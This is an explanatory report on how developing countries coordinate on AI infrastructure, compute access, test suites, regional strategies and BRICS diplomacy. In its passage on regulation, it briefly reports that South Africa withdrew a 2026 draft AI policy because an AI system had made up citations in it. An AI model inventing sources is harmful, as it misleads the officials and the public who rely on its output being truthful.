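# How developing countries coordinate on AI safety, access and the sharing of benefits

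## Who the Global South is and what it lacks in AI

Most developing countries use artificial intelligence that foreign firms built, on chips that foreign firms own. Since about 2023 their governments, regional organisations and researchers have tried to change this together. They seek shared computing power, press for access to foreign models, test those models in their own languages and ask for a say in the rules. These countries are usually called the Global South, a political grouping of the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. The group includes countries north of the equator, such as India, and excludes Australia, which lies south of it.

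The American activist Carl Oglesby used the term "Global South" in 1969, in an essay on the Vietnam War, and it spread in the 2000s as a less condescending replacement for "Third World". No treaty defines which countries belong. The UN's trade and development body includes all of Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea, and all of Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. The closest thing to a membership list is that of the Group of 77, a bloc of now 134 developing countries that negotiates together at the UN. The two lists differ in places. Mexico, for example, left the Group of 77 after joining the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, but most people still count it as part of the South.

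Some scholars prefer the label "Global Majority". Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, apply it to countries in the same five regions that share a history of "socioeconomic marginalization" and whose communities now count, on racial grounds, as "ethnic minority groupings". The label covers nearly the same countries as "Global South", but it groups them by what happened to their people rather than by their stage of development. It also reflects the fact that most of humanity lives in these countries. The phrase "ethnic minority groupings" is awkward to apply to a state, since Nigerians, for example, are not a minority in Nigeria. It better fits migrants and their descendants in Western countries.

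A third definition is based on AI itself. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the group as countries outside the core of the AI production chain (from chips to finished products), infrastructure supply and rule-making.

Income is also an imperfect test, because a country can change income group when its statistics are revised, without any change in what it can do with computers. Every July the World Bank sorts economies, 218 of them at the last count, into four groups by national income per person. In July 2026, according to the Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Jordan moved up a group largely because its statisticians found the economy to be nearly 10 percent bigger than they had thought, and Togo moved up because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7 percent.

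### Hard cases

Definitions of the Global South differ most over whether to include China. In a speech that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2024, Xi Jinping told a summit of BRICS, a bloc named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, that his country would keep its "roots in the Global South". *Xi Jinping champions the cause of Global South* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, defines the term broadly enough to include China, as emerging and developing countries with a similar history, stage of development and political aims. At the UN, the bloc of 134 countries issues its statements as "the Group of 77 and China" because China supports the group but doesn't count itself a member.

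By income, China still belongs to the Global South, though only just. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped* places it in the upper-middle-income group in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Why China Doesn’t Want to Join the Ranks of the World’s Developed Countries* (2026) noted that China is nearing the high-income line, which fits poorly with its image as champion of the South. The Chinese newspaper Global Times replied within days, in *The 'developed country' label is actually a trap* (2026), that a high income does not make a country developed, and that the label would give China duties beyond its stage of development and divide it from other developing countries. Marketplace's *China, the world's second largest economy, considers itself "developing." Why?* (2026) gives a simpler reason for China's view of itself, that almost a fifth of its population still lives in poverty, though that share depends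 on the poverty line used.

Judged by AI capacity, China falls outside the Global South. Its firms build frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. In 2026 one of these firms released Kimi K3 for anyone to download, and Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, called it the largest such model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). Okolo and Raji keep China in the Global Majority but call it "a notable exception" to the concentration of AI resources in the West. Cai and Guan place it alongside the United States and leave it out of their table of Global South countries. Because their work comes from a Chinese university, this omission is probably better evidence of China's position than the speeches are. The classification matters in practice because a Chinese offer of models or data centres is South-South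 cooperation (cooperation among developing countries) only if China belongs to the Global South. Otherwise it is help from a great power, and the recipient has reason to read the terms as warily as it would read American ones.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are rich, nearly everyone there is online, and both buy advanced foreign chips for large data centres. They rank 15th and 19th, ahead of Brazil and India, on the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of how ready 195 governments are to use AI. Cai and Guan include them in the Global South, with some hesitation, as "capital-driven hub states" that still depend on outsiders for chips and models. But most of Europe relies on the same suppliers, so that dependence cannot settle whether the two states belong. The term "socioeconomic marginalization" does not describe Abu Dhabi very well either. The remaining reason to include them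 is political, since both states have chosen to belong to the Group of 77.

India meets every criterion for belonging to the Global South, but it is an unusual member. It is a lower-middle-income country, about 65 percent of its people use the internet, and it imports its best chips. But it also produces roughly 7.6 percent of the world's AI publications, and in 2024 its cabinet approved a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion over five years. Indian diplomats speak for poorer countries in international forums, while Indian industry pursues its own advantage. Cai and Guan warn that India, Brazil and the Gulf states are "not necessarily faithful agents of the South's collective interests".

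Fiji, a Pacific state of fewer than a million people, is undisputedly part of the Global South. It has no national AI strategy and ranks 108th on the readiness index. Its AI projects, in disaster warning, climate adaptation and public health, rely largely on UN agencies and regional programmes, and its government takes part in AI diplomacy mainly through the Pacific Islands Forum. Yet about 75 percent of Fijians are online, a higher share than in India. The two countries want different things from acting together. In Cai and Guan's view, the stronger members of the Global South care about their own industries and about influence over technical standards, while the weaker ones want infrastructure and the money to pay for it.

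So the label describes a political alignment well enough and is a poor guide to what any one member can do with AI.

### How countries come to depend on foreign AI

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train the model, a program feeds it enormous amounts of text or images, repeatedly measuring how far off its predictions are and adjusting the numbers slightly. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027.

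Inference happens after training, when someone sends the finished model a question and the model computes an answer. A single answer costs little, but a health ministry that sends millions of questions a day needs chips for as long as the service runs. The word "compute" covers the chips for both training and inference, as well as the data centres and electricity they need. A country can skip training by using other people's models, as most do, but it still needs machines for inference, and a foreign cloud company often owns them.

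Most American developers of frontier models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on local machines and adapt them, for instance to a language that the developer neglected. Such models are not fully open source, because developers seldom publish the training data or the full technical details. Cai and Guan go somewhat too far in concluding that countries which download these models cannot independently audit them or substantially change their core behaviour, because anyone with the weights can test the model as much as they like and retrain it, sometimes drastically. But without the training data, they cannot trace where a behaviour came from. Cai and Guan are more convincing about cost, since a free download still needs chips and engineers to run it.

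An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. Both have since changed their names, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

### Five capacities

The AI divide is the gap between countries in their ability to build, run, use and govern AI. Cai and Guan break that ability into five capacities, which is useful because few countries are equally weak in all five.

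The first gap is in infrastructure, which includes electricity, networks, data centres and chips. In high-income countries, 94 percent of people use the internet, compared with 23 percent in low-income countries, according to UN figures cited in *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Closing the gap in internet use by 2030 would cost an estimated $2.6 to 2.8 trillion.

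Research covers publications, patents, models and local-language datasets. By the count Okolo and Raji use, China holds 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents and the United States holds 14.2 percent. All other countries, including rich ones, hold the remaining 16 percent or so.

Capital is even more unevenly distributed. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI in 2025, and $285.9 billion of it, or 83 percent, went to the United States. China received $12.4 billion and Britain $5.9 billion, so the rest of the world shared about $40 billion. These figures exclude state funds, so they understate spending by China and the Gulf monarchies.

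The shortage of skills begins long before university. Okolo and Raji quote an estimate that around 70 percent of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Trained researchers often leave for foreign technology companies, which offer salaries and equipment that local employers cannot match. Danish points out that the South already has large stores of data and an abundance of young people, more than a billion of whom will enter the workforce in developing countries within a decade. He worries that without the other capacities, these countries will supply data and cheap labour while the returns go elsewhere.

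Regulation, the last of the five, means both laws and an office with staff who can enforce them. Okolo and Raji found that 13 of the African Union's 55 members had an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. Even drafting a policy, which is easier than enforcing one, can go wrong. In April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft that proposed six new bodies, including a regulator and a safety research institute. It soon withdrew the draft because it contained citations that an AI system had made up. Cai and Guan also doubt that the country had the money or the specialists for those bodies.

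A country's capacity to govern AI can far exceed its capacity to run it, as in Rwanda. Its cabinet approved Africa's first national AI policy in 2023, and it has the highest governance score in sub-Saharan Africa. But it has only about three data centres, and only 32 percent of its people are online. A Rwandan official may know what rules the country needs for AI in its clinics and still have nowhere in the country to run a large model. Mexico has the opposite problem. About 83 percent of Mexicans are online and the country has some 65 data centres, but its senators have introduced more than 60 bills on AI since 2018 without passing a dedicated law.

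These comparisons are rough. A server room and a giant campus each count as one data centre, and Cai and Guan give two totals for the United States, 5,400 and 4,438, from different sources. The readiness index gives considerable credit for policy documents. Egypt scored a perfect 100 for policy capability but ranks 86th in the world for innovation. The gap between Rwanda and Mexico is too wide for these faults to explain, but a difference of ten places in a ranking may not reflect a real difference between countries.

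The capacities also depend on one another. A regulator without computing power cannot run the tests its law requires, and a government without trained staff cannot judge what a cloud company is selling it. Funding one capacity may therefore achieve little while another is missing.

### Chronology

Most joint efforts to deal with the divide are recent. The dates of the UN resolutions and of China's 2024 and 2025 proposals come from Cai and Guan.

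- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 78/265, which ties AI to sustainable development and the digital divide.
- May 2024: South Korea and Britain hold the second summit, in Seoul.
- 1 July 2024: The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/311, which China promoted, on help for countries that want to build AI capacity.
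- July 2024: The African Union endorses a continental AI strategy.
- September 2024: UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which calls for stronger international governance of AI.
- September 2024: China presents an action plan for AI capacity building at UN headquarters.
- February 2025: France and India chair the third summit, in Paris.
- July 2025: China proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
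- August 2025: The General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a first session due in Geneva in July 2026.
- February 2026: India hosts the fourth summit, in New Delhi.
- July 2026: Twenty-nine founding countries sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, as the Chinese state commentary *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026) records.
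- September 2026: Xi Jinping proposes an open-source AI community at the BRICS summit, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South* (2026).

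## What coordination means and which forms it takes

Governments coordinate when each does something it would not have done alone, on the understanding that the others will do their part. A summit or joint text may lead to coordination, but only if governments then spend, buy, regulate or vote differently. Developing countries have so far produced many more joint texts on AI than changes of this kind.

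### Four forms of joint action

Exchanging information is the least demanding form. A regulator in Ghana might send a colleague in Senegal the results of a model test, a draft contract or an account of why a hospital trial went wrong. Both give up some staff time and accept some embarrassment, since the most useful reports are about failures and ministries prefer to publish successes. The exchange fails when the reports cover only successes, when a result from one country does not hold in the next, or when nobody in the receiving office can use the information. Cai and Guan want neighbouring countries to go further and accept each other's trial results in five fields, including public health and digital identity, so that nobody has to repeat a trial. This would be a big concession, because regulators would rely on tests they did not run.

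When countries pool resources, they put money, machines, data or staff into something they all use. They also give up some control. A shared computing centre, for example, has to be in one country, under that country's law, and somebody has to decide whose work runs first. Pooling fails mainly because members can often benefit without contributing. It can also fail because the host country comes to treat the shared asset as its own.

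Governments can also bargain together, buying a cloud service or access to a model as one customer. They hope to get a lower price or terms that none of them could get alone, such as the right to move their data to another supplier. In return, each gives up the right to sign its own deal. This is hardest to accept for the largest buyer, which gains least from the group, and a supplier can break up the group by offering that buyer a private discount. Joint bargaining also fails if the members need different things, or if there is only one serious supplier and it can afford to lose the sale.

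Governments that vote together agree on a position before a meeting and hold to it. This costs almost no money, but it means giving up their own positions and sometimes a favour that a great power would have offered for their vote. The Group of 77 has enough members to pass any resolution in the UN General Assembly, but such a resolution does not oblige anyone to supply chips. Numbers matter less in bodies that decide by consensus, where one objector can block a text. A voting bloc can then stay united by agreeing only on wording too vague to require anyone to act.

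### Who pays for a shared test suite

Pooling has a difficulty that simple arithmetic brings out. Suppose that ten countries want a test suite, meaning a set of questions and scoring methods for checking whether AI models give safe and accurate answers in their languages. The suite costs $5 million to build. Each country would gain $1 million from having it, say by avoiding bad purchases. (The figures are invented.)

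A country that built the suite alone would spend $5 million to gain $1 million, so none does. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $500,000 for something worth $1 million to it, and the group nets $5 million. But once the suite exists, anyone can use a copy. A country that lets the other nine pay nets $1 million, twice what it would net by paying its share. Every finance ministry can work this out, and each country that drops out raises the cost for the rest.

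| Countries that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $500,000 | $500,000 | none left out |
| 8 | $625,000 | $375,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 6 | $833,000 | $167,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 5 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 4 | $1,250,000 | a loss of $250,000 | $1,000,000 |

If only five countries pay, none of them gains anything on balance. They therefore have no reason to go ahead, even though the ten countries together would be $5 million better off if they did.

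One remedy is a conditional pledge, under which no country owes anything unless all ten sign. A country that refuses then loses the suite, so it has to choose between a net gain of $500,000 and nothing. But the others may not stick to the condition. If one country holds out, the other nine would still gain about $444,000 each by building the suite anyway, and the holdout knows that.

The members could instead keep the suite on a server and let only those who pay use it. This is technically easy, and keeping the questions secret helps because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass them. But it shuts out countries that are too poor to pay, even though serving one more user would cost almost nothing.

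Compulsory dues would also work if members accept a penalty for falling behind on payments, and so would outside money. If a development bank covers half the bill, five willing countries can pay the other half at $500,000 each and still gain more than they pay. The bank will probably want some influence over what the suite tests, as will a single large member that pays the whole bill because it expects to gain more than $5 million.

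Real cases are harder than this one. India would gain more from such a suite than Fiji would, so splitting the cost equally would drive small members away. The suite would also need upkeep because models change every few months, so members would argue over money again with every annual budget.

### What the regional groups have done

The African Union's continental strategy is the most developed of the regional texts. The Union's Executive Council, made up of its members' foreign ministers, endorsed it in Ghana in July 2024. According to Okolo and Raji, it covers five areas:

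- the benefits of AI for African development
- infrastructure, skills and research
- the reduction of risks
- work with industry
- regional and international cooperation

The drafters also sorted the risks in their own way. European law ranks AI systems by how dangerous their use is. The African strategy groups risks by what they threaten:

- the environment, for example through electronic waste and the water that data centres use
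- people whom a biased or leaky system harms
- the wider economy and society, including jobs and equality between the sexes
- African values and indigenous knowledge

Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that could serve as the basis for a binding regional instrument. Until one exists, enforceable rules have to come from national parliaments, each on its own timetable. Nigeria's House of Representatives gave four consolidated AI bills their second reading in December 2024. The bill Okolo and Raji examine in detail requires risk assessment but does not sort risks into categories.

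At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed an Africa Declaration on AI that set a target of $60 billion for an Africa AI Fund. That is more than total private investment in AI in 2025 outside the United States, China and Britain. Ten months later, *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, still counted the fund among "emerging mechanisms" and also described the work of the new Africa AI Council as "emerging".

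The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) prefers voluntary guidelines, such as its 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics for companies and governments. Malaysia set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network while it chaired ASEAN in 2025. The network is meant to build skills in each member country and coordinate among them. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a panel in New Delhi in February 2026 where Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, discussed the network. He warned that standards are not put into practice unless an agency can enforce them, and he wanted permanent institutions to continue the work. Digital Watch lists long-term funding for the network among the questions the panel left open.

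ASEAN's chair rotates every year, and its priorities change with it. The Philippines, the chair in 2026, encouraged small firms to adopt AI. Singapore, the next chair, announced plans in June 2026 that include shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). It also wants to bring the members' approaches to AI governance closer together (Goh, 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*). In November 2026, Malaysia called for closer ASEAN-China cooperation on governance frameworks and safeguards (The Star, 2026, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*). These aims are compatible, but a safety network needs years of steady funding, and the chair's priorities change every January.

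Latin American and Caribbean ministers adopted a declaration on ethical AI in Santiago in October 2023 and another in Montevideo a year later, with a roadmap for joint work. Neither declaration binds its signatories. The region's most tangible joint product, the language model LatAm-GPT, came from research bodies. A Chilean AI centre coordinates more than thirty institutions that supply data for the model. Contributors generally keep ownership of their data and license it for agreed uses.

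### BRICS from Rio to New Delhi

BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They asked the United Nations to lead in writing global rules and warned that AI must not widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The statement created no fund or obligations. In the summit's main declaration, the leaders presented it as one of the meeting's significant results, alongside a text on climate finance (BRICS, 2025).

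India took the BRICS chair in 2026. When the foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May, they could not agree on a joint communiqué because Iran and the United Arab Emirates were on opposite sides of a war in the Middle East, so India issued a chair's statement instead. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that, in the statement's passage on AI, the ministers stressed cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. The members had no known disagreement over this passage, but it was not issued in a joint text. In a joint statement the same year, the bloc's science academies wrote more bluntly that the concentration of AI capability in a few countries and firms was deepening the digital divide (BRICS Science Academies, 2026).

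BRICS leaders agreed in September 2026 on a New Delhi Declaration of 140 paragraphs. They recognised that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth, as 朱 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. They also welcomed a network of business incubators and agreed to continue considering a fund for start-ups. India's year in the chair included more than four hundred meetings in thirty cities, according to the text reprinted in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). Despite these meetings, the members still had no common budget for AI fourteen months after Rio, and the question will pass to China when it takes the chair in 2027.

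The joint arrangements that already serve users grew instead from established centres. South Africa's government pays for a national supercomputing centre and lets researchers from neighbouring countries use it. LatAm-GPT is also built around an established centre. Both resemble the case in which one member builds the test suite and lets the others use it. This avoids the dispute over shares but leaves the neighbours dependent on the host's budget and goodwill.

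### Four types of country and no third pole

Cai and Guan put the thin record down largely to how different the countries are. They classify them by two things, namely what a country can do with AI and what its government wants from AI rules. For ability they use three grades, from low to medium-high. They left out a "high" grade on purpose, because in their view virtually no country in the Global South comes near the United States or China across the board. To place a country, they look at two or three kinds of hard data and then at its policy documents, budgets and foreign partnerships. The result is four types:

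- Development-first countries have low to medium ability and treat AI as a tool for farming, health, schooling and poverty reduction. Most African Union members belong here, including Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda.
- Rule-balancing countries have medium ability and use voluntary regional guidelines to keep some room between American, European and Chinese rules. The main examples are Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia, along with ASEAN as a whole.
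- Sovereignty-shaping countries have medium-high ability and want their own computing power and their own rules. Cai and Guan name India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and, on some issues, South Africa.
- External-embedding countries have little ability and take their rules from the European Union, the UN's culture and science agency UNESCO or a regional body. Most are small Pacific and Caribbean states.

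The typology's two measures, ability and orientation, are less independent than it suggests. Cai and Guan write that the island states borrow rules because of structural limits, not lack of will. If so, these states' "orientation" is mostly another sign of low ability. The typology is still useful for guessing which countries will disagree and about what. For example, Kenya could benefit from a joint cloud contract, while India can get decent terms alone and would have to give up some freedom to join.

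Cai and Guan conclude from these differences that the Global South will not soon become a "third pole", an organised bloc with its own influence in AI governance. Its members differ too much in ability and want different things from regulation. They also depend on different outsiders, some on American cloud services, others on Chinese equipment and open models, and others on European legal templates. Cai and Guan instead expect loose coordination by issue. Countries that agree about affordable computing or local-language data would work together on that and act separately on other issues. They would also pick the forum that suits each issue, for instance the G20 group of large economies for computing, UNESCO for ethics and BRICS for technology.

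The BRICS meeting of May 2026 fits this argument well. A dispute over a war held up a joint text that included AI, and a group that dealt only with AI would have been less exposed to that dispute. But Cai and Guan overstate the evidence that coordination by issue is already under way. Several of their examples are further declarations: one by G20 digital ministers in 2024, a joint one by India, Brazil and South Africa, and a BRICS text that encouraged policy exchange through a study group. Another example is India's national AI programme, which is not coordination between countries. Their best example is Masakhane, a network that builds datasets and tests for African languages, but researchers run it, not governments.

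They admit most of this, saying that coordination has mostly stayed at the level of declarations and working groups, without funding arrangements, mutual recognition of standards or joint purchasing. The evidence is therefore stronger for their claim that no bloc is forming than for their claim that countries are coordinating by issue instead. That second prediction is hard to disprove if a communiqué is enough to count as coordination. The founding of WAICO in the same month as their report complicates this a little because WAICO is a permanent organisation, but its sponsor is China, which they do not count as part of the South.

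They also point out that joint action in any forum requires money for staff, travel and dues, and that the countries that need it most are the least able to pay.

### Lessons from farms and hospitals

South-South cooperation is much older than AI, and Sharma and Munga draw on two earlier cases. From the 1970s, and on a larger scale in the 2000s, Brazil's agricultural research agency took farming techniques developed on the Cerrado, Brazil's tropical savannah, to Mozambique, Ghana, Senegal and other African countries. The partners set up research centres, and yields improved in some regions. Elsewhere the methods suited neither the land nor the local institutions, and in some cases they contributed to worn-out soil and water shortages. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then adapted them to need less water. Sharma and Munga conclude that a country needs skilled people of its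 own to adapt what it borrows, even from another developing country.

India's Pan-African e-Network linked Indian universities and hospitals with African ones in the 2000s and 2010s for distance teaching and remote medical consultations. India also provided training and credit. The project ran late, and participants were often unsure who was responsible for what. Sharma and Munga blame these problems on a top-down design that made the project bureaucratic, and they judge its results moderate. They expect unclear responsibility to do more damage in AI, because AI systems change quickly and need constant attention.

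Their article appeared days before India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which they hoped would strengthen cooperation. They propose three approaches.

The best-supported form of coordination is building on existing programmes. India's computing scheme, for instance, could exchange technical staff and methods with the Africa AI Council. South Africa's supercomputing centre and LatAm-GPT show that existing institutions can take in partners from other countries. Copying the Indian scheme would be harder. Sharma and Munga concede that it depends on a large budget, many engineers and bargaining power, which smaller countries lack.

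They also want "practice spaces", where the people who run AI projects meet regularly and try things out. Each would be a working group on a single bottleneck, such as computing or language data, with a fixed term and a duty to produce something usable, such as shared guidance on purchasing. The fixed term should keep the group from becoming another forum that only talks. But it does not resolve Gobind's worry about ASEAN, because an agency with a budget still has to apply the guidance and keep it up to date after the group dissolves. ASEAN's safety network is probably the closest thing to a practice space that governments have set up so far, and its long-term funding was unsettled in early 2026.

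In the third proposal, Sharma and Munga argue that governments should commit their own funds first, with local firms as co-investors, and let donors and development banks add to that. Otherwise, they warn, cooperation may deepen dependence. The summit's main text did not include such commitments. By the summit's close, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed a declaration, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* puts the number at more than 90 and describes the principles as voluntary.

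The advice to pay first is sound for Brazil or India but hard for the poorest countries to follow. A government that would gain $1 million from the imaginary test suite may still be unable to find $500,000 this year. Cai and Guan propose a common financing window, with the World Bank, regional development banks, UN agencies and richer developing countries paying on behalf of low-income ones. As of July 2026, this was only a recommendation.

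## Compute: location, ownership and usable time

A minister who asks for "access to compute" may want chips located in the country, chips that its government or firms own, or affordable hours on chips anywhere. A country can have one of these without the others. Malaysia hosts data centres that American companies own. A start-up in Nairobi can rent chips in Ireland by the hour. A ministry can own a cluster at home but get little use from it because the power supply is unreliable.

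### What each kind of access secures

A government has legal power over the machines on its territory and can inspect them, tax them or, as a last resort, cut off their electricity. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, points out that a host country could demand an audit before anyone trains a model there. Norway already makes data centre operators register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads. But hosting gives local people no right to use the chips, and a foreign owner can still be subject to the laws of its home country. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement issue warrants for data that an American company holds in any country. Hosting also uses up scarce resources. In Brazil, data centres compete with farms for water, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*.

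An owner decides who gets time on the chips and at what price, and doesn't rely on a lease that a foreign provider could end. But the owner must pay up front for machines that become outdated within a few years, then buy replacements from the same few foreign suppliers. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that judging a country's control only by where the data are stored can overstate it, because control also depends on ownership and supply chains.

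Renting compute is the fastest way to get work done. The customer needs no building and no engineers to replace failed parts, and can move to newer chips when they appear. But the data may leave the country, the bill often comes in dollars, and the provider can raise its price or close the account.

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty over compute as a range, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. Nearly every country imports its AI chips, so almost none can have full control, and in practice countries choose which dependence to accept.

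### Where the data centres are

Developing countries have built data centres quickly. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a World Bank Group paper, counts almost 3,000 in emerging and developing economies since 2000, more than half of them from the past few years. Most are in Asia, led by China, Malaysia and Indonesia. Brazil and Mexico are the main hubs in Latin America. Nigeria and South Africa have each attracted more than $5 billion in foreign data centre investment since 2020.

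The paper also tracks which regions foreign investors come from. The table totals the paper's figures for foreign investments that companies announced between 2016 and September 2025.

| Destination | Announced foreign investment | Share from North American firms |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | $336 billion | 59% |
| East Asia and Pacific | $244 billion | 55% |
| North America | $98 billion | 20% |
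| Latin America and Caribbean | $49 billion | 71% |
| Africa | $33 billion | 39% |
| Middle East | $29 billion | 69% |
| Emerging Europe | $10 billion | 60% |

Africa's total of $33 billion over almost ten years is less than a tenth of what private investors put into AI worldwide in 2025. North American firms have a smaller share in Africa than in any other region except North America, because African companies account for $8 billion of the total.

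These figures exclude what firms spend at home, which is most of the Chinese and American build-up, and include some announced projects that will never open. They also miss recent deals. Aykut and colleagues put Chinese firms' 2025 plans for Brazil at $41 billion, most of which must have come after September, since the Latin American row contains only $6 billion from all of East Asia. As a rough cross-check, the United States, China and Europe account for about 85 percent of data centres' electricity use.

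### The Oxford census of AI chips

Because a data centre may contain no AI chips, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the places where customers could rent AI chips. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer menus of six large cloud companies, three American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Each company groups its data centres into "regions", clusters of linked buildings near a named city, and customers must choose one. For every region, the researchers recorded which Nvidia AI chips the company offered, chiefly the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100, then the newest. They also interviewed ten experts.

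They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered the chips, and 49 of those were in China or the United States. The H100 was on offer in eight American regions and one Dutch one. The researchers then sorted the remaining countries into three groups:

- The "Compute North" had A100s or H100s, which are good enough for training models. It contained fifteen countries besides the United States and China, and India was the only one from the Global South.
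- The "Compute South" had only V100s, which are better suited to running finished models. Its thirteen members included Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa.
- The "Compute Desert" had no AI chips for hire from these companies. It contained every other country in the world.

The interviews suggested that cloud companies put their newest chips, used for training, in America because the first large group of AI developers was there. Developers elsewhere could send training jobs to America with little loss of speed, so these chips stayed there even as demand grew abroad. Distance matters more for running a model, because users of a voice assistant, for example, notice the delay when the server is far away. Cloud companies therefore spread their older chips more widely.

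The census counted regions, not chips, so a region with a hundred chips counted the same as one with tens of thousands. It also left out Google's own AI chips, private clusters such as Meta's, and government supercomputers. The interviewees generally thought American regions held more chips of any given type. If so, the real gap was wider than the count showed. The labels are also loose, and Lehdonvirta told TIME that they are just an analogy. Norway and Spain were in the Compute Desert. The researchers wrote that all low-income and lower-middle-income countries were there too, but they placed India, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income, in the Compute North.

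The same team later repeated the census with nine cloud companies that hold about 70 percent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, and that 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. The United States and China together had 48 of the regions, or 36 percent, down from 49 percent in the first census. South Africa was the only African country with any of these regions, and Brazil the only South American one, although the first census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru. The two censuses covered different companies, so the comparison is rough.

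The new study also looked at who owns the data centres and who designs their chips. Its abstract, which circulates in China as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), treats territory, the owner's nationality and the chip vendor's nationality as separate levels of sovereignty. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only 26 regions are in the United States, so at least 61 of the American-run ones are abroad.

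### What an idle chip costs

Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a cluster pays for itself only if its users keep it busy, which is why most large clusters serve many customers. In an invented example, a cluster of 1,000 chips costs $20 million a year, including wear, power, buildings and staff. It offers 8.76 million chip-hours a year (1,000 chips times 8,760 hours), which cost about $2.28 each if users fill them all. Each used chip-hour costs about $2.85 if users fill 80 percent of them, and about $11.40 if they fill only 20 percent.

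Owning becomes cheaper than renting when the share of hours that users fill exceeds $2.28 divided by the rental price.

| Rental price per chip-hour | Use at which owning costs the same |
|---|---|
| $2.50 | 91% |
| $3.00 | 76% |
| $4.00 | 57% |
| $6.00 | 38% |

In 2025 cloud companies rented out the H100 for roughly $2 to $4 an hour. This cluster would have to be busy more than half the time to match the $4 rate, and it could not match the $2 rate even if it were always busy.

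Few small countries have enough AI developers to keep 1,000 chips busy. Suppose four neighbours each need 200 chips on average. If each builds its own 1,000-chip cluster, together they spend $80 million a year, and each chip-hour used costs $11.40. If they share one cluster, they spend $20 million a year, or $5 million each, and each chip-hour used costs $2.85.

Sharing also smooths demand. Suppose each of the four countries needs 200 chips on average, and its need typically varies by 100, or half. If their needs vary independently, the variations partly cancel out, and their combined need varies by about 200 chips around an average of 800, or a quarter. Demand would still exceed the 1,000 chips about a sixth of the time, so the members need a rule about whose work waits. They save much less if they all need the chips at once, for instance because their universities share a thesis deadline.

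### Who pays and who gets time

LUMI, a supercomputer in the Finnish town of Kajaani, is a working example of a shared cluster. It has 11,912 AI-capable chips from AMD. The European Union and a group of countries paid for it. Half of its time goes to applicants from across Europe, and the other half to the contributing countries in proportion to what they paid. This rule prevents many arguments, but it works only if members can pay and nobody expects the host to seize the machine.

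India subsidises computing time instead of buying a national cluster. Under its AI programme, private cloud companies bid to supply chips, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the bill for approved users, such as start-ups, universities and public bodies. In late 2025 the scheme listed about 38,000 chips at an average of about 65 rupees (under one dollar) an hour, though that average includes chips cheaper than the H100. The government pays only for the hours people use, so the companies bear at least part of the risk of idle machines. The scheme serves Indian users, so it does not directly help countries such as Nepal or Kenya.

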